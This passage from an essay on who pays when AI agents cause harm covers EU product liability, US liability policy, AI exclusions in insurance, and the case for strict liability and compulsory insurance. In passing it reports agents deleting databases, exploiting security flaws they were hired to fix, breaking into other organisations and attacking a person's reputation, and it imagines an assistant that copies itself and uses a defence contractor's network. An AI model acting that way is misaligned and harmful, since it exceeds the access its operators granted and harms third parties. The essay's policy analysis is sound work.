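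An EU patient who fell ill after a dropped order could therefore sue the software firm, and perhaps the developer of its model. If the wholesaler had built the agent for its own use, the wholesaler would count as the manufacturer. The patient would still have to persuade the court that a stock-ordering program was unsafe because it left a line out of an order. The ten pharmacies could not claim under the directive, because they are companies and lost only sales.

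Most losses in recorded agent failures would also fall outside it. PocketOS and the car rental firms are businesses, the renters lost time and perhaps money, and Scott Shambaugh suffered an attack on his reputation. A family would have a much better case if an agent deleted their photographs.

Courts can help claimants who lack evidence. A court can order a firm to disclose relevant documents, and can presume a defect if the firm refuses. If technical complexity would make a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help a patient who has no access to the agent's logs, but only if the patient knows that an agent was involved.

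### Liability in place of new rules in the United States

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than on new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

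It is unclear how far existing law can move the loss, because there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm or how careful a developer must be. The developer and the operator both shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

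Liability may depend heavily on what a company knew. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers whose models broke into other organisations to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked (Tucker, 2026, in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*). The comparison suggests a failure to take care, but in England and much of the United States, a tiger's owner is liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Proposals for strict liability raise the question of whether the law should treat AI agents the same way.

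A lawsuit may soon test what safeguards developers owe the public. Blycha and colleagues describe *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which California filed on 16 November 2026 after the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

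Even if the courts settle these questions in favour of victims, liability will leave some losses uncompensated. A teacher who spends a weekend repairing a chemistry wiki, for example, has little to claim and would pay more for a lawyer than the time was worth. The developer then has little reason to take that loss into account, and unless a rule covers it, nobody else has to either.

### Insurance when there is no attacker

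A company's cyber insurance typically pays for its business interruption, system recovery and legal costs. Most policies require a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data, but an agent that drops an order or deletes a database may have used only the access its operator gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent that a company hires to fix security flaws exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. There was no hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

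Insurers differ on such cases. Most are clarifying their existing wording instead of excluding AI, and QBE says it will keep covering conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Some may not count an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, says cyber policies will cover some agent losses but that cases without a conventional attacker are harder. His company sells specialist cover, so he has an interest in saying this, but the wording of ordinary policies supports his view.

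The patients would depend on general liability insurance, a different policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Until recently, these policies usually didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago. Insurers ended that cover with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

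In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policies introduced optional AI exclusions. One, form CG4047, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained model that can create content such as text or code. An agent that writes purchase orders with a language model would probably fit that definition. Insurers and policyholders could still disagree about whether an illness arose out of the agent, the clerk's failure to notice or both. The exclusions are now spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses haven't checked whether their own policies include one (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

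A wholesaler could therefore have a cyber policy that pays only for security events and a liability policy that excludes generative AI. Neither would cover the dropped order. This moves the case from the top row of the first table to the second, or to the third if the wholesaler can't pay. In that case, the insurer's exclusion would leave a patient who has never seen the policy with a loss.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one mistake can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective goods before anyone noticed. Jenny Soubra of the insurance data company Verisk told Claims Journal that some insurers are discussing targeted exclusions for events in which a single model contributes to losses at many organisations.

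Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 wholesalers from the earlier common-cause example. It expects to pay £200,000 a month, or £200 per wholesaler. If the agents failed independently, a reserve of £20 million would almost certainly be enough, since it would cover ten dropped orders in the same month. If a shared flaw made all 1,000 fail together, the bill would be £2 billion, and the reserve would cover 1% of it.

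### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, an operator would pay for the harm its agent caused even if it had been careful. This matters when a reasonable precaution leaves some risk. If the clerk catches 95% of dropped orders, the patients still have an expected loss of £10 a month. They would bear that loss under negligence, because the wholesaler took care. Strict liability would shift it to the wholesaler, which would then have a reason to limit how many such orders it gives the agent. Strict liability also seems fairer, since the wholesaler chose the agent and keeps the savings.

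A patient would no longer need to prove carelessness, but would still need to prove who caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the group ends up connecting through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

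Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through "algorithmic corporations" with identifiable human owners, and that each action carry a digital certificate. Blycha and colleagues want a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. Either scheme would make an agent's actions easier to trace, but not its omissions.

Sometimes everyone knows whose agent failed but not whom it harmed. In the earlier example, where 15 patients go into hospital instead of the usual ten, there is only a one in three chance that the dropped order caused any given admission. Courts normally require more than an even chance, so all 15 could lose, although the wholesaler probably harmed five of them. If 25 patients went into hospital, the chance would be 60%, all 25 could win, and the wholesaler would pay for ten illnesses it didn't cause. A court could instead award each of the 15 a third of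 their loss. The total would about match the harm the wholesaler caused, but courts have accepted proportional awards only in special cases. In 1980, for example, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug recover from its makers according to each maker's market share, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken.

Strict liability also doesn't help victims when the firm has no money to pay them. This is the main argument for compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, so they don't have to work out which company's software was at fault. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund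 for agents could pay patients harmed by a bankrupt wholesaler, or the victims of an agent that nobody can trace.

Neither arrangement deals with a flaw that strikes 1,000 operators at once, because their insurers might all fail together. American nuclear operators partly address this problem with a shared pool. Each must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy pays, they all contribute to the pool. AI developers could fund a similar pool, which would also give them a reason to look for flaws in one another's models.

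The remaining objection is that higher costs could stop people from using agents that do far more good than harm. The wholesaler's agent saves £3,000 a month, so the wholesaler would keep it if insurance cost about £200, the patients' expected loss. But insurers have little claims history and might charge £4,000 to be safe. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would impede the use of agents if operators had no practical way to manage it or insure against it. A rule that covered only agents could push the wholesaler back to a clerk who forgets orders more often.

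These objections are weakest for physical injury. Injury claims have a natural limit, insurers have long experience of pricing them, and insurance money matters most to people who can no longer work. The law could therefore make operators strictly liable for injuries if their agents could foreseeably cause them. Operators would have to insure against those injuries up to a fixed amount, and a fund would cover cases where no insurer pays. For purely financial losses, strict liability would bring back the problem of limitless claims. A pharmacy can negotiate a delivery guarantee or insure its own sales, though this is harder for one with a single supplier. The patient would still have to pay the £60 in taxi fares.
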